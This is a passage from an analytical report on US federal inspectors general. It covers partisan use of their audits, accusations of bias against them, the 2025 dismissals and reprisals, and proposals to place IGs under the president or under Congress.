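IGs had written critical reports before 2007, but Democrats had less opportunity to use them. John Kerry cited some of Clark Kent Ervin's reports on homeland security in his 2004 campaign against Bush, when Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. Secretary Ridge criticised Ervin, even though Ervin was a friend of Bush and hoped he would win. Ervin thought an IG could not time reports to protect the president.

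| Year | Presidency | House | Senate | Main use of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Kerry cited reports in his campaign |
| 2007 | Republican | Democratic | Democratic | Democratic chairs held hearings and requested more work |
| 2013 | Democratic | Republican | Democratic | House Republicans held hearings on the IRS |
| 2018 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Republican chairs held hearings on the FBI's conduct under Obama |
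| 2019 | Republican | Democratic | Republican | Senate Republicans held hearings on the FBI's Russia investigation |
| 2025 | Republican | Republican | Republican | Democrats criticised Hegseth, mainly in public statements |

The cases from 2007 and 2013 fit the usual expectation that reports attract more attention when the president's opponents can call hearings. Those from 2018 and 2019 fit it less well. Republicans were eager to examine a Justice Department run by a Republican president's appointees because the conduct in question dated largely from the Obama administration and had affected Trump. A committee's interest seems to depend on whether the party that runs it expects to gain from the subject. Divided government makes that more likely when the subject is the current administration, but a party that controls both Congress and the White House can still use reports against its predecessors.

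Six well-known episodes cannot show how most reports fare, and party control is not the only influence. Senator Grassley, a Republican, criticised the resistance to oversight of the Bush administration, which was also Republican. Party control can also affect whether an IG's office survives. In 2006 House Republicans quietly added a provision to a defence bill that would have closed the office of Stuart Bowen, the special IG for Iraq reconstruction, who had exposed waste there. Susan Collins, a Republican senator, helped to publicise the provision, and Congress reversed it.

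When the president's party controls Congress, the minority can still ask an IG for help. During Trump's second term, Neal, the senior Democrat on the Ways and Means Committee, and a colleague wrote to TIGTA about a press report that the president was directing the IRS to investigate Democratic donors and left-leaning nonprofits. The request resembles Issa's in 2012 with the parties reversed, except that Neal is not a chairman and cannot call hearings on the result, as Issa could.

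### The defence of political use

An IG's recommendations need outside support, and members of Congress who hope to embarrass an opponent have a strong incentive to read and publicise a long report. Members are also elected to argue about how the government behaves, and their arguments are usually better when they rely on an audit instead of rumour.

The IRS case gives this defence some support. Before the report came out, the agency accepted seven of George's nine recommendations and proposed weaker alternatives to the other two. It later carried out all nine and abolished the lists of names. Partisan rivalry also brought out facts that the first audit had missed. Democrats had a strong incentive to look for liberal groups on the lists, and their complaints led to the second audit.

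The FBI's record suggests that publishing a report can sometimes be enough to get an agency to act. When Glenn Fine reported in March 2007 that the bureau had misused its power to demand personal records without a court order, Director Robert Mueller accepted responsibility and promised changes the same day, 11 days before Fine testified to the House Judiciary Committee. In 2019, Director Christopher Wray ordered more than 40 corrective steps on the day Horowitz's report appeared. Both directors knew that hearings were likely, so the prospect of political attack may have helped, but neither needed a member of Congress to exaggerate the findings first.

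Members have a right to argue from the facts in a report, but they have claimed more than those facts support. Republicans who said in 2013 that the IRS had singled out Tea Party groups by name were repeating what George had found, but those who blamed the White House went beyond his findings. Cummings had a good case that liberal groups had suffered too, but his office overstated it when the 2017 report came out. Voters had to wait more than four years after the first accusations, and through a presidential election, for George's account of the other groups.

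Some of the people harmed had little power over the events. At the July 2013 hearing, Cummings told Hofacre how painful it had been to hear of threats to her and her family. She had been a Cincinnati employee following her supervisor's instructions.

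## Accusations that inspectors general are partisan

Politicians who dislike a report often attack the IG who wrote it. Democrats suspected George of letting Republicans shape his tax audit, and Hegseth called the Defense Department's IG process "weaponized" before the Signal report came out. Such attacks tend to mix four accusations, each of which needs different evidence.

| Accusation | What would support it | What is too weak on its own |
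|---|---|---|
| The president chose the IG for party loyalty | Party work combined with thin qualifications, or a record of why the president chose this person | A past political job or a donation |
| The IG picks targets by party | Similar cases that the IG pursued in one party and ignored in the other | A list of targets from one party |
| The IG softens or delays findings to protect the administration | Drafts, emails or staff testimony about what changed and why | A mild or late report |
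| The IG serves the opposition in Congress | Leaked drafts, private dealings with one party's staff, or findings that the evidence does not support | The opposition's use of a report |

An IG can be guilty of one of these without being guilty of the others. For example, a president may pick a loyal party member who turns out to be a tough auditor, or a career auditor with no party history may hold back a report to please a cabinet secretary.

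### The Waxman study

Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Government Reform, wanted to know whether presidents obeyed the rule that party must play no part in choosing an IG. The committee's minority staff published *The Politicization of Inspectors General* on 21 October 2004, twelve days before a presidential election, and revised it the following January. The report compared every Senate-confirmed IG whom Bill Clinton and George W. Bush had appointed under the 1978 Act, using public biographies, Senate testimony and donation records.

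Political experience meant any work in the White House, in a political post at an agency, for a member or committee of Congress, or for a national party, as well as any run for federal office. Audit experience meant work in an OIG, at GAO or at a private accounting firm.

| | Clinton's 32 IGs | Bush's 11 IGs |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked in a White House of the president's party | 0 | 4 (36%) |
| Had any political experience | 7 (22%) | 7 (64%) |
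| Had given money to federal candidates | 8 (25%) | 6 (55%) |
| Had audit experience | 21 (66%) | 2 (18%) |

A difference this large in political experience would arise about one time in 50 if both presidents had drawn at random from the same pool. But there were only 11 Bush appointees, so each one moves the percentage by nine points, and the result depends heavily on how experience is defined. Glenn Fine counts as politically experienced because he had been counsel to a Senate committee, which is arguably good preparation for an officer who must report to Congress. Earl Devaney, a former Secret Service agent, counts as having no audit experience, although the law lists investigations among the qualifications for an IG. Government Executive reported that, as Interior's IG, he spent three years on the task force that pursued the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, and that the department's former second-ranking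 official pleaded guilty.

The comparison of White House experience is also somewhat unfair to Bush. Clinton took office after 12 years of Republican presidents, so few people with recent experience in a Democratic White House were available to him at first. Bush could hire people who had worked in his father's White House, and three of his four appointees with White House experience came from there.

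The White House did not respond to the study and the committee's Republican majority declined to comment, according to Government Executive's *Report alleges politicized appointments to inspector general positions* (2004). Time's *Federal Watchdogs Under Fire* (2008) attributed the study's figures to the House committee without mentioning that the minority's staff had produced them.

Even so, the study is fair evidence that Bush chose more people with ties to his party than Clinton had. The staff acknowledged that such ties do not mean an IG will behave improperly. They listed questionable conduct by IGs under Bush but did not look for similar conduct under Clinton. Some of their examples involved acting or military IGs who were not among the 11.

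### From background to conduct

The four inspectors general who had worked in the White House had very different records. Janet Rehnquist, the IG of Health and Human Services, delayed an audit of Florida's pension system after a call from Governor Jeb Bush's chief of staff. Bush, the president's brother, was running for re-election. GAO concluded that Rehnquist had not properly looked into the consequences before agreeing to the delay. Robert Cobb went from the White House to NASA. According to Time, a disciplinary panel recommended his dismissal because he had told NASA's administrator about audits and FBI search warrants and let him try to direct investigations.

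Clark Kent Ervin had run for Congress as a Republican, yet his reports on homeland security were critical enough for John Kerry to use against Bush. The fourth was George, whose tax audit embarrassed a Democratic administration, so it is little evidence of how he would have treated a Republican one. Stuart Bowen, another former Bush aide, was not counted because his office fell outside the 1978 Act. He had helped Bush in the 2000 Florida recount and later identified billions of dollars lost in Iraq.

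Inspectors general in Democratic administrations have also been accused of softening their findings. Charles Edwards, the acting Homeland Security IG under Obama, oversaw an inquiry into Secret Service agents who had hired prostitutes in Cartagena, Colombia. *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness* (Hudak and Wallack, 2016) recounts employees' allegations that Edwards ordered them to remove damaging material, including evidence about White House staff.

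Those who investigate an IG may have party motives too. In 2007 Waxman, by then the committee's chairman, accused Howard Krongard, the State Department's IG, of blocking investigations to protect the Bush administration. Seven current and former employees had supplied the allegations, which Krongard called inaccurate. Government Executive's *Waxman blasted for handling of State IG probe* (2007) reports that Tom Davis, the senior Republican, accused Waxman of "grossly exaggerated and inflammatory charges". They disagreed partly over whether Krongard's aide had pressed two whistleblowers to give depositions instead of interviews. This mattered because committee rules limited the majority's freedom to publicise depositions without consulting the minority.

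### The hospital survey of 2020

In the last week of March 2020, staff of the Health and Human Services OIG called 323 hospitals in 46 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico to ask how they were coping with Covid-19. The hospitals described severe shortages of testing supplies and waits of a week or more for test results. They were also short of protective equipment, worried about having enough staff and ventilators, and confused by conflicting guidance from different levels of government. The OIG published the answers on 6 April and said it was not reviewing the department's response to the pandemic.

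At a briefing that day, President Trump called the findings wrong, demanded the IG's name and asked whether politics had played a part. The next day he tweeted that she had spent eight years with the Obama administration and had not talked to the officials in charge, and he called her report "Another Fake Dossier!"

The acting IG was Christi Grimm, a career employee who had joined the office in 1999. She had worked there throughout the George W. Bush and Obama presidencies and for three years under Trump, so her employment history is no evidence that she served the Democrats.

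The complaint about consultation has slightly more merit. Brett Giroir, the admiral in charge of testing, said he had learned of the problems from the news media that morning, about two weeks after the calls began. He thought someone should have told him earlier if the shortages were so serious. But officials' views could not have changed what hospitals said they lacked. The survey was a quick snapshot of self-reported problems. To rebut it, Trump needed to show that hospitals had the supplies or that Grimm's staff had misreported their answers, and he did neither.

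### The appointments of 2025 and 2026

After dismissing 17 IGs in January 2025, Trump explained, "They're not my people," according to *Undoing Accountability*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen (Pasternak, 2026). Few presidents have said so plainly that they expect IGs to be on their side. By early 2026, the Senate had confirmed eight of Trump's IG nominees. Six had served in one of his administrations, and at least three had worked for the head of the agency they now oversee.

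Cheryl Mason was a senior adviser to Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, until July 2025, and became his department's IG in August. Christopher Fox advised Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, before becoming the intelligence community's IG. John Walk, the Agriculture Department's IG, had been a senior adviser to the secretary and, earlier, a lawyer in Trump's White House. Anthony D'Esposito, the Labor Department's IG, had been a Republican congressman from New York.

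Pasternak argues that nobody can credibly investigate an agency run by a former boss, and claims that presidents had made only one such appointment in four decades, in 1981. But the appendix to the Waxman study lists two Clinton appointees with similar histories. Michael Bromwich had been an assistant to the attorney general before becoming the Justice Department's IG, and Wilma Lewis had held a political post in Interior's legal office before becoming IG there. The number of such appointments in a single year, however, is new.

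The White House describes its nominees as highly qualified and says Trump is restoring integrity to government. Some of the nominees also know their departments well. Mason had chaired the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over benefits, and in 2026 her fellow IGs elected her to lead CIGIE. But at least one appointee, Health and Human Services IG T. March Bell, has described the job in a way that is hard to reconcile with the Act. He spoke of investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump" and the head of the agency, according to Executive Functions. Goldsmith also notes there that career officials still run most IG offices, largely because of a 2022 law on who may fill vacancies.

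Critics also accuse the new IGs of choosing targets by party. Broadwater (2026), in *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*, reports that they have shifted their attention from their own agencies to alleged fraud in the states. One attacked Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, and another singled out Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general. Federal IGs have good reason to examine states that spend federal money, so establishing bias would require comparing how the same offices treated Republican-led states with similar problems.

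D'Esposito's record is mixed. At a campaign event in 2026, he told New Yorkers that they had "no choice anymore but to vote Republican", which is direct evidence of partisanship. Yet his office investigated Lori Chavez-DeRemer, Trump's labor secretary, over alleged travel fraud and other misconduct. Her chief of staff and deputy chief of staff resigned, and she later left too. By August, the office had not published its report. Two unnamed people told the news site NOTUS that D'Esposito had dismissed the official leading part of that inquiry soon after he arrived.

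### What lies behind the NOTUS account

NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (August 2026) is the fullest account of the new IGs at work. Most of its sources are unnamed employees, but some of its claims have firmer support.

| Claim | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mason ended public alerts about urgent problems | Two unnamed people; Mason confirmed it | The alerts were burdensome and had little impact |
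| She stopped briefing congressional committees before publication | Two unnamed people and a Senate aide; Mason confirmed the change | She briefs members on publication, if they ask |
| She cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors | Drafts that NOTUS obtained | The subject was outside the report's scope |
| She made changes because Collins asked for them | Unnamed employees | She passes on his concerns but decides for herself |
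| Brian Harrison, acting IG at Housing and Urban Development, called IGs "the strong right arm of the secretary" | A recording | Independence should reduce friction |
| Cabinet departments' OIGs are issuing fewer reports | Published counts | None reported |

Harrison's view had some historical support. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act also hoped that an IG would be a good agency head's strong right arm, but it added that the IG must stay independent enough to report to Congress.

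*Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, found that cabinet departments' OIGs issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than they had averaged from 2020 to 2024. Loyalty to Trump could explain the drop, but staff losses are a simpler explanation. The average office had lost 19 per cent of its staff since December 2024, and the three with the deepest cuts, at Treasury, Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. Report counts also cannot show whether the reports themselves have become less critical.

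Mason's admissions are therefore better evidence than the totals. She told NOTUS that her office was waiting for the department to explain its workforce plans before raising concerns about staff cuts. She also dismissed medical staff's warnings of shortages as "hearsay", although an auditor could have checked them against vacancy figures. Her changes gave Congress less notice and the public fewer early warnings. The changes look like capture by management. It is harder to say whether party loyalty motivated them, because Collins is both a Republican politician and her legal supervisor.

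### What researchers have measured

Few studies test whether an inspector general's political background changes the reports. Most instead count reports, money or subjects, and relate these to politics around the office.

*The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, by Kempf and Cabrera (2019), is the closest test of whether legal protections make IGs independent in practice. They counted the completed audits and closed investigations in 21 half-yearly reports from each of 54 OIGs, covering April 2005 to September 2015, and looked for changes when the presidency, the majority in Congress or the agency's leadership changed. Output varied with who was president and with how close the office was to the president, though audits and investigations followed different patterns. IGs appointed by the president also produced more than those appointed by agency heads.

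Kempf and Cabrera stress that they found no evidence of anyone directing the IGs' work. Their study covers only two presidents, Bush and Obama. Obama took office during a financial crisis and soon signed a huge stimulus law, which gave IGs much more spending to oversee, so a change in their output after 2009 may have nothing to do with party.

Hudak and Wallack measured each OIG's performance by dividing the money it recovered by its budget for each year from 2004 to 2014. They then compared the results with the number of political appointees in each agency's leadership. OIGs in agencies with more appointees recovered less per dollar of budget, and the link was strongest for Senate-confirmed appointees. They infer that appointees obstruct IGs, but agencies also differ in how much there is to recover. The Social Security Administration's OIG returned almost $40 per dollar, partly because it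 audits enormous benefit payments, while the State Department's returned about one dollar. Housing and Urban Development also does not fit the theory well, because it had many appointees and one of the highest returns.

Drolc examined nearly 40,000 reports from 49 offices and found no clear difference in the range of subjects between IGs appointed by the president and those appointed by agency heads. He also found that offices cover more subjects when the president and Congress disagree, but this is weak evidence about partisanship, since an office could cover many subjects and still treat one party leniently in all of them.

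*Three Essays on Congressional Governance in the 21st Century* (Kinnard, 2026), a draft dissertation, found that party control had no consistent effect on OIG budgets or on appropriations committees' instructions. Invitations for OIG staff to testify did follow a political pattern, particularly among Republicans. Kinnard suggests that members avoid interfering with audits because they want to quote a source the public trusts. Of 244 nominees for Senate-confirmed IG posts since 1981, only six faced a roll-call vote and three met serious opposition, so until recently the parties seldom fought over the appointments.

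The closest comparison for the effects of divided government comes from research on the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Always Watchful*, a study of GAO reports from 1995 to 2022, found that Congress used GAO more when congressional priorities matched the president's. GAO answers only to Congress, while IGs also answer to agency heads, so the result may not apply to IGs.

None of these studies measures the tone of IG reports or their timing around elections. A researcher could measure both by removing names and dates from the reports, asking readers to rate how severe each finding is, and comparing the same office's reports before and after a new IG arrived.

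### Why two principals make the accusation hard to refute

An IG mostly examines the administration in office, so a critical report usually helps the president's opponents in Congress, whoever wrote it. A report that finds nothing serious helps the agency head. Either result looks like favoring one side, and an IG who has kept both the agency head and Congress fully informed can still be accused of favoring each of them in the same year.

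A critical report can be much stronger evidence that an IG is partisan when the fault it alleges does not exist, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an IG secretly favours the opposition, and the agency has a serious fault. A fair IG would report it 90 per cent of the time and a partisan one always would. When the report appears, the observer should raise the suspicion only to 11 per cent. Now suppose the agency has no such fault, and a fair IG would wrongly allege one 5 per cent of the time and a partisan IG 60 per cent of the time. A critical report should then raise the suspicion to 57 per cent.

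It is therefore more useful to ask whether the finding is true, which critics can often check because a report sets out its evidence. When an IG reports no wrongdoing, it is much harder to judge whether the reason was partisan, and an honest IG who found nothing has little evidence with which to answer the accusation.

Judging IGs by their work would help with both problems. Federal News Network's November 2026 commentary *Focus on how a 'good' inspector general performs* proposes assessing them on concrete factors, but concedes that this would not solve everything. An IG who finishes a damaging audit in October of an election year would still help the challengers by publishing it and the incumbent by waiting. An IG who had followed a rule of publishing every audit as soon as the agency's time for comment ran out, under presidents of both parties, could point to that record when accused of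 partisanship, though the rule would not remove the effect on the election.

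## Reprisals against inspectors general and proposals to give them a single master

A record of treating both parties alike can help an IG answer accusations of bias, but it cannot stop a president from dismissing the IG. Congress cannot dismiss an IG, but it can weaken one by cutting the office's budget, holding a hostile hearing or staying silent when the executive branch attacks the IG.

### What each side can do

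| | President and agency head | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| The IG's job | The president can dismiss an IG he appointed or replace an acting one; the head of a smaller agency can dismiss its IG | The Senate can reject a nominee, or confirm one with close ties to the agency |
| Money and staff | The White House can hold back funds and restrict hiring | It can cut the budget or abolish the office |
| Information | Officials can delay or refuse records and interviews | Committees can subpoena the IG's own files |
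| Reputation | They can call the IG partisan | Members can do the same at a hearing |
| Protection | The president can overrule a secretary who obstructs the IG | It can withhold money from an agency that obstructs the IG |

The president can act against an IG faster than Congress can. A dismissed IG may lose access to the building within hours, while Congress usually needs months and a majority in both chambers to change a budget. But Congress can also use its power over budgets to help an IG. When the Commerce Department threatened to withhold records from its IG, Congress used its control over the general counsel's funding to obtain them, according to Just Security.

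Members of the president's own party can be especially useful to IGs. In the autumn of 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withheld money from CIGIE, which trains IGs' staff and helps run their hotlines and websites. An OMB spokesman told CBS News that IGs had become "corrupt" and "partisan" and in some cases had "lied to the public". OMB backed down after Senate Republicans objected, according to *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026).

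A shortage of money or staff is harder to recognise as a reprisal than a dismissal is. Executive Functions reports that the administration has restricted hiring and limited funding across IG offices. The Justice Department's OIG decided not to investigate allegedly political dismissals at the FBI, partly because of "limited resources". A staff shortage might force an office to decline such a case, but an office afraid of the president could give the same reason.

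Goldsmith blames Congress for much of the IGs' present weakness, mainly because the Senate has confirmed nominees who do not seem committed to independence. Cheryl Mason told senators at her hearing, "I work for the president and the secretary," and added that if confirmed she would also work for their committee. Her answer acknowledged that an IG serves both the agency head and Congress, although a secretary's general supervision of an IG does not make the secretary the IG's employer. Good Morning America reports that the Senate confirmed her 53 to 45, with no Democrat in favour.

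### The dismissals of 1981 and 2025

On 20 January 1981, his first day as president, Ronald Reagan dismissed all 15 confirmed and acting IGs. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) reports that Representatives Fountain, a Democrat, and Frank Horton, a Republican, warned that this could politicise the job. Reagan then renominated five of the dismissed IGs, and Fountain said in April that this had eased his concerns. He still thought Reagan had done serious damage by making IGs look like political appointees, "who expect to be removed with each change in administrations".

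Some members of Congress urged later presidents to keep the IGs they inherited, and until 2025 new presidents did so. But presidents of both parties removed individual IGs later in their terms. Barack Obama moved to dismiss one in 2009, Donald Trump two in 2020 and Joe Biden one in 2024. Members of Congress objected each time.

On the night of 24 January 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office told IGs across the government in a two-sentence email that the president was dismissing them because of "changing priorities". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, their agencies then shut them out of their devices, networks and buildings.

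The best figure for the number of IGs Trump dismissed that night is 17, from Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). Cornett (2025), in *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired by Trump*, counts the IGs of 18 agencies, which may be because one IG can serve two agencies. Totals of around 20 include people whom Trump removed later, and Public Citizen had counted 21 by March 2026.

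"Changing priorities" could describe any change of president and identifies no fault in any IG's work. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump was retaliating or trying to prevent unwanted investigations. It points to Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG, whom Trump kept even though a panel of fellow IGs had found misconduct in 2024 and recommended that Biden consider removing him. Trump's decision to keep Cuffari makes it hard to believe that he was removing poor performers, but it does not establish retaliation, because Trump had appointed Cuffari in his first term and may have wanted IGs of his own choosing.

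Eight of the dismissed IGs sued. Justice Department lawyers replied that the president may remove an IG "at any time and with no preconditions", TribLive reports. They pointed out that the statute puts the power of removal and the duty to notify Congress in separate sentences. This is a weak reading, since the second sentence requires notice at least 30 days "before the removal".

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Inspector General Act, because he had given Congress neither the required notice nor the detailed reasons. She still refused to reinstate the IGs, because Trump could then send the notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. In her view, losing those 30 days was not irreparable harm.

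Reyes did not decide whether the notice rule is constitutional, which she considered a close question. Three days after the dismissals, Goldsmith (2025) had argued that the rule is probably unconstitutional and that the removals were therefore probably lawful, even though Trump had defied the statute. Reyes also postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it did on 29 June 2026. The Clearinghouse still lists the IGs' case as ongoing.

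The notice period was supposed to let Congress find out which investigations a removal might disrupt and allow an orderly handover. If courts will not reinstate an IG removed without notice, a president who ignores the rule risks little beyond criticism and perhaps an award of back pay.

### When the dismissal followed a complaint

In the spring of 2025, René Rocque, the acting IG of the Education Department, was reviewing the department's large staff cuts. Officials delayed or refused her requests, and in May she took the problem to Secretary Linda McMahon, according to NOTUS. She then told Congress, to which she also reported, that her office had faced "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" when it sought documents, staff and information, and that this prevented it from doing its job.

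Trump replaced her in June, less than two weeks after she reported to Congress. He wrote to Congress that new leadership would better reflect "the changed priorities of my Administration (as compared to the previous one)". He also cited *Seila Law*, a 2020 Supreme Court decision on the president's power to remove those who assist him. Neither reason explains why he replaced her in June, since the administration had changed in January.

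A rough calculation suggests that coincidence is unlikely. Just Security counted at least three IGs whom Trump demoted and replaced in 2025 after the January dismissals. If he had chosen three of the 35 presidentially appointed posts at random over about 40 weeks, a given office would have had about a 0.4 per cent chance of changing hands in any two-week period. But the timing does not establish the motive. The department may have wanted Rocque gone because of her audit, whether or not she wrote to Congress.

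Replacing her did not end the dispute. The office's final report on the staff cuts has a section on the limits the department placed on the auditors' work. In another report, published in summer 2026, the OIG noted that the department would not even provide an organisation chart.

The evidence of reprisal is weaker in the case of Joe Allen, acting IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed people, that the White House removed him as his office was preparing to notify Congress by letter that the agency was not cooperating. Allen had also tried to give federal prosecutors information relevant to their case against Letitia James, New York's attorney general, whom the agency's director had accused of mortgage fraud. Either action could have led to his removal, as could something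 unrelated. If the account is right, the removal came before the letter reached Congress, so it could have delayed or prevented the complaint as well as punished him for it.

The shortest gap between criticism and dismissal was at the US Agency for International Development. Trump dismissed its IG, Paul Martin, in February 2025, a day after Martin's office warned publicly about the effects of dismantling the agency. Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, call this retaliation. The timing makes that likely, but Trump had dismissed 17 other IGs less than three weeks earlier, most of whom had not recently published a damaging report.

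The evidence of motive is much stronger in an earlier case. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's IG, told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the House later impeached Trump over the affair. When Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, he told reporters that Atkinson had done a terrible job and had taken a fake report to Congress. Trump cited the disclosure as a reason for his displeasure, which he did not do in Rocque's case.

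By the OIG's count, the Department of Homeland Security delayed or refused the office's requests for information more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". Inspector General Cuffari complained to Congress on 2 March 2026 that Secretary Noem and her team had obstructed him. He included a reply in which the department's general counsel urged him not to communicate with Congress about the matter. The general counsel could give that advice, but the Act did not allow him to order an IG to keep quiet about a serious problem.

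At a hearing, members of both parties attacked Noem over the obstruction and her advertising campaign, and Trump then dismissed her. Cuffari had an advantage that Rocque apparently lacked, because Republicans were angry with Noem and the White House may already have wanted her out. An IG who complains to Congress is in much more danger when the president sides with the agency head and the majority party does nothing.

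### Effects on staff and output

According to July 2026 figures from the Partnership for Public Service, cabinet departments' OIGs had lost 19 per cent of their staff and were issuing 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports. The staff and report figures do not cover exactly the same periods, but by a rough calculation each remaining employee was producing about 5 per cent more audit reports than before and about 7 per cent fewer investigative reports.

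Staff losses could therefore explain the whole fall in audits and most of the fall in investigative reports, without any change in the IGs' attitudes. The administration would still bear some responsibility, because it restricted hiring. The figures may also understate the eventual effect. An audit can take a year or more, so work on some of the reports in this period probably began before the dismissals.

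Vacancies are a less reliable sign of damage. On 17 October 2025, 28 Senate-confirmed IG posts were empty and only five had a nominee, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *President Trump’s firing of inspectors general threatens government accountability and efficiency*. But Goldsmith would rather have career officials run these offices quietly than see the Senate fill them with Trump's allies. NOTUS supports his view only in part. It cites a senior OIG official who described acting career officials as too frightened to do much, and another who said that employees feared the consequences of writing anything their IG would not want to publish. Both officials are unnamed and may be unhappy with new management.

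Nobody has shown how much money the dismissals have cost. Just Security cites a report by a Senate committee's Democratic staff that credited the dismissed IGs with more than $50 billion in potential savings and recoveries in fiscal year 2024. Their offices continue to find savings, so only some of that sum is at risk.

### Three remedies

Jay Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, describes IGs as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their statutory independence, and thinks the debate over how to fix them is nearing a decisive point. Of the three main remedies, two would give IGs a single master, and the third would keep both and try to protect IGs better.

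| | The president's officer | Part of the legislative branch | Two principals, with more protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could dismiss the IG | The president, for any reason | Congress, if it copied GAO's rules | The president or agency head, within limits |
| Direct access to agency systems | Yes, while the president allows it | Probably not | Yes |
| Power to make arrests | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
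| Who controls what Congress hears | The president | The IG | The IG, with comments from the agency head |

### Making the IG the president's officer

This remedy follows the Office of Legal Counsel's 1977 advice, except that the IG's master would be the president instead of the agency head. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, made the constitutional case in a brief supporting Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department IG who defended the president's power to remove IGs. The group argued that a president may normally dismiss at will the officials he appoints, and that none of the Supreme Court's exceptions covers IGs. In its view, reinstating the plaintiffs would have made executive officials less accountable.

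There is also a good practical argument. A president cannot watch every department and may want honest reports on how his secretaries behave. Officials might speak more freely to an IG who would not repeat their words to a congressional committee. Cuffari's inquiry into Noem suggests that a president may tolerate, or even welcome, an IG who exposes a secretary.

Supporters also complain that IGs answer to nobody. The Washington Examiner's *The inspectors general have a circle of unaccountability* objects that IGs largely police one another through CIGIE. GAO (2026) found some basis for such complaints. CIGIE's Integrity Committee, which examines allegations against IGs and their senior staff, had reviewed many cases late and had not documented everything it should. But GAO recommended improving the committee, which would not require giving the president control of IGs.

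Republicans in the House have gone further with H.R. 9725, a bill to abolish CIGIE and transfer some of its work to OMB. Under a version published in July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), OMB's director would mediate disputes over reviews that involve more than one IG office's jurisdiction, except in intelligence matters. The director would also help coordinate training for IG staff. The bill would give the White House a larger part in running IGs' affairs, though it falls well short of making them the president's officers.

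In a letter to the House Oversight Committee, 15 former IGs opposed moving control of oversight into the president's office (Roth, Dahl and colleagues, 2026). Their concern is reasonable, since OMB had called IGs corrupt and withheld CIGIE's money months before. John Roth, a former Homeland Security IG, adds in POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs* that CIGIE let IGs speak together when they needed to tell Congress about threats to their independence. An IG in dispute with an agency would find it harder to make that case alone.

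The larger problem is misconduct that the president wants to hide. An IG who worked only for the president could investigate a secretary who had fallen out of favour, but the president could make the IG drop an inquiry into a favourite or into the president's own orders. Congress might never learn of the inquiry, and presidents, like agency managers, are reluctant to report their own failings.

### Moving IGs to the legislative branch

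Just Security proposes the opposite remedy of moving IGs into the legislative branch alongside GAO. GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early, for cause and after a hearing. The president still appoints the comptroller general, but a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates. An IG with similar protection could have reported the Education Department's obstruction without fearing reprisal from the White House.

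IGs would lose a lot by moving to the legislative branch. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that because Congress can remove the comptroller general, he may not exercise executive powers. Many IGs' investigators carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests, and after the move IGs would probably have to give up these powers. They would also lose their place inside the agency. Today an IG's staff can open files directly in an agency's cloud systems, while an outside auditor usually has to ask for copies.

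GAO's head is much safer from dismissal than an IG, but this has not secured agencies' cooperation or removed the pressure on staff to be careful. NOTUS has reported that some agencies will not comply with GAO inquiries that originated with Democratic members of Congress. A GAO employee told the site that the office had not started a couple of jobs in 2025 because "they were not going to go anywhere", and that staff were spending extra time on the tone of reports because they were nervous about the administration's reaction.

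Laguarda wants IGs to serve Congress, but his reasoning counts against the move. He thinks they are valuable to Congress because they are "hard-wired" into the executive branch and know their agencies well. If they stopped helping agencies enforce rules against the public, as he recommends, they would have less use for police powers but would still need them to investigate corrupt employees and contractors. Congress could take only the auditors, though this would separate auditing from investigation, which it deliberately combined in 1978.

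IGs would still face party politics if they worked for Congress alone. An IG could find it hard to refuse a chairman who wanted an investigation before an election, and agencies would have more reason to suspect the motive behind every request.

### Keeping two principals and strengthening protection

Eichenthal and colleagues would keep the present arrangement but add fixed terms, protection from dismissal without good cause, and safeguards for IGs' budgets. A president could then dismiss an IG only with evidence of misconduct or neglect, not because of "changing priorities".

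*Slaughter* makes this much harder for IGs whom the president appoints, but Congress may be able to get around it by having department heads appoint them instead. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) argues that the ruling left intact *United States v. Perkins* (1886), which allows Congress to restrict the removal of lower-ranking officers when it gives department heads the power to appoint them. In July 2026 a federal judge relied on *Perkins* in rejecting the government's claim that the Constitution forbade Congress to protect Mary Comans, the dismissed chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

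Congress could apply this to the big departments by letting secretaries appoint their IGs and dismiss them only for cause. But the person under audit would then choose the auditor, and the Senate would lose its vote on the nominee. The legal argument is also uncertain, because no court has settled how IGs fit into this scheme. Baker and colleagues defend such protections partly because a superior can overrule a lower-ranking officer. That reason may not cover IGs, since an agency head normally cannot stop an IG's audit. A defender could reply that an IG's recommendations are not binding, so the president keeps control of policy even if he cannot control the audit.

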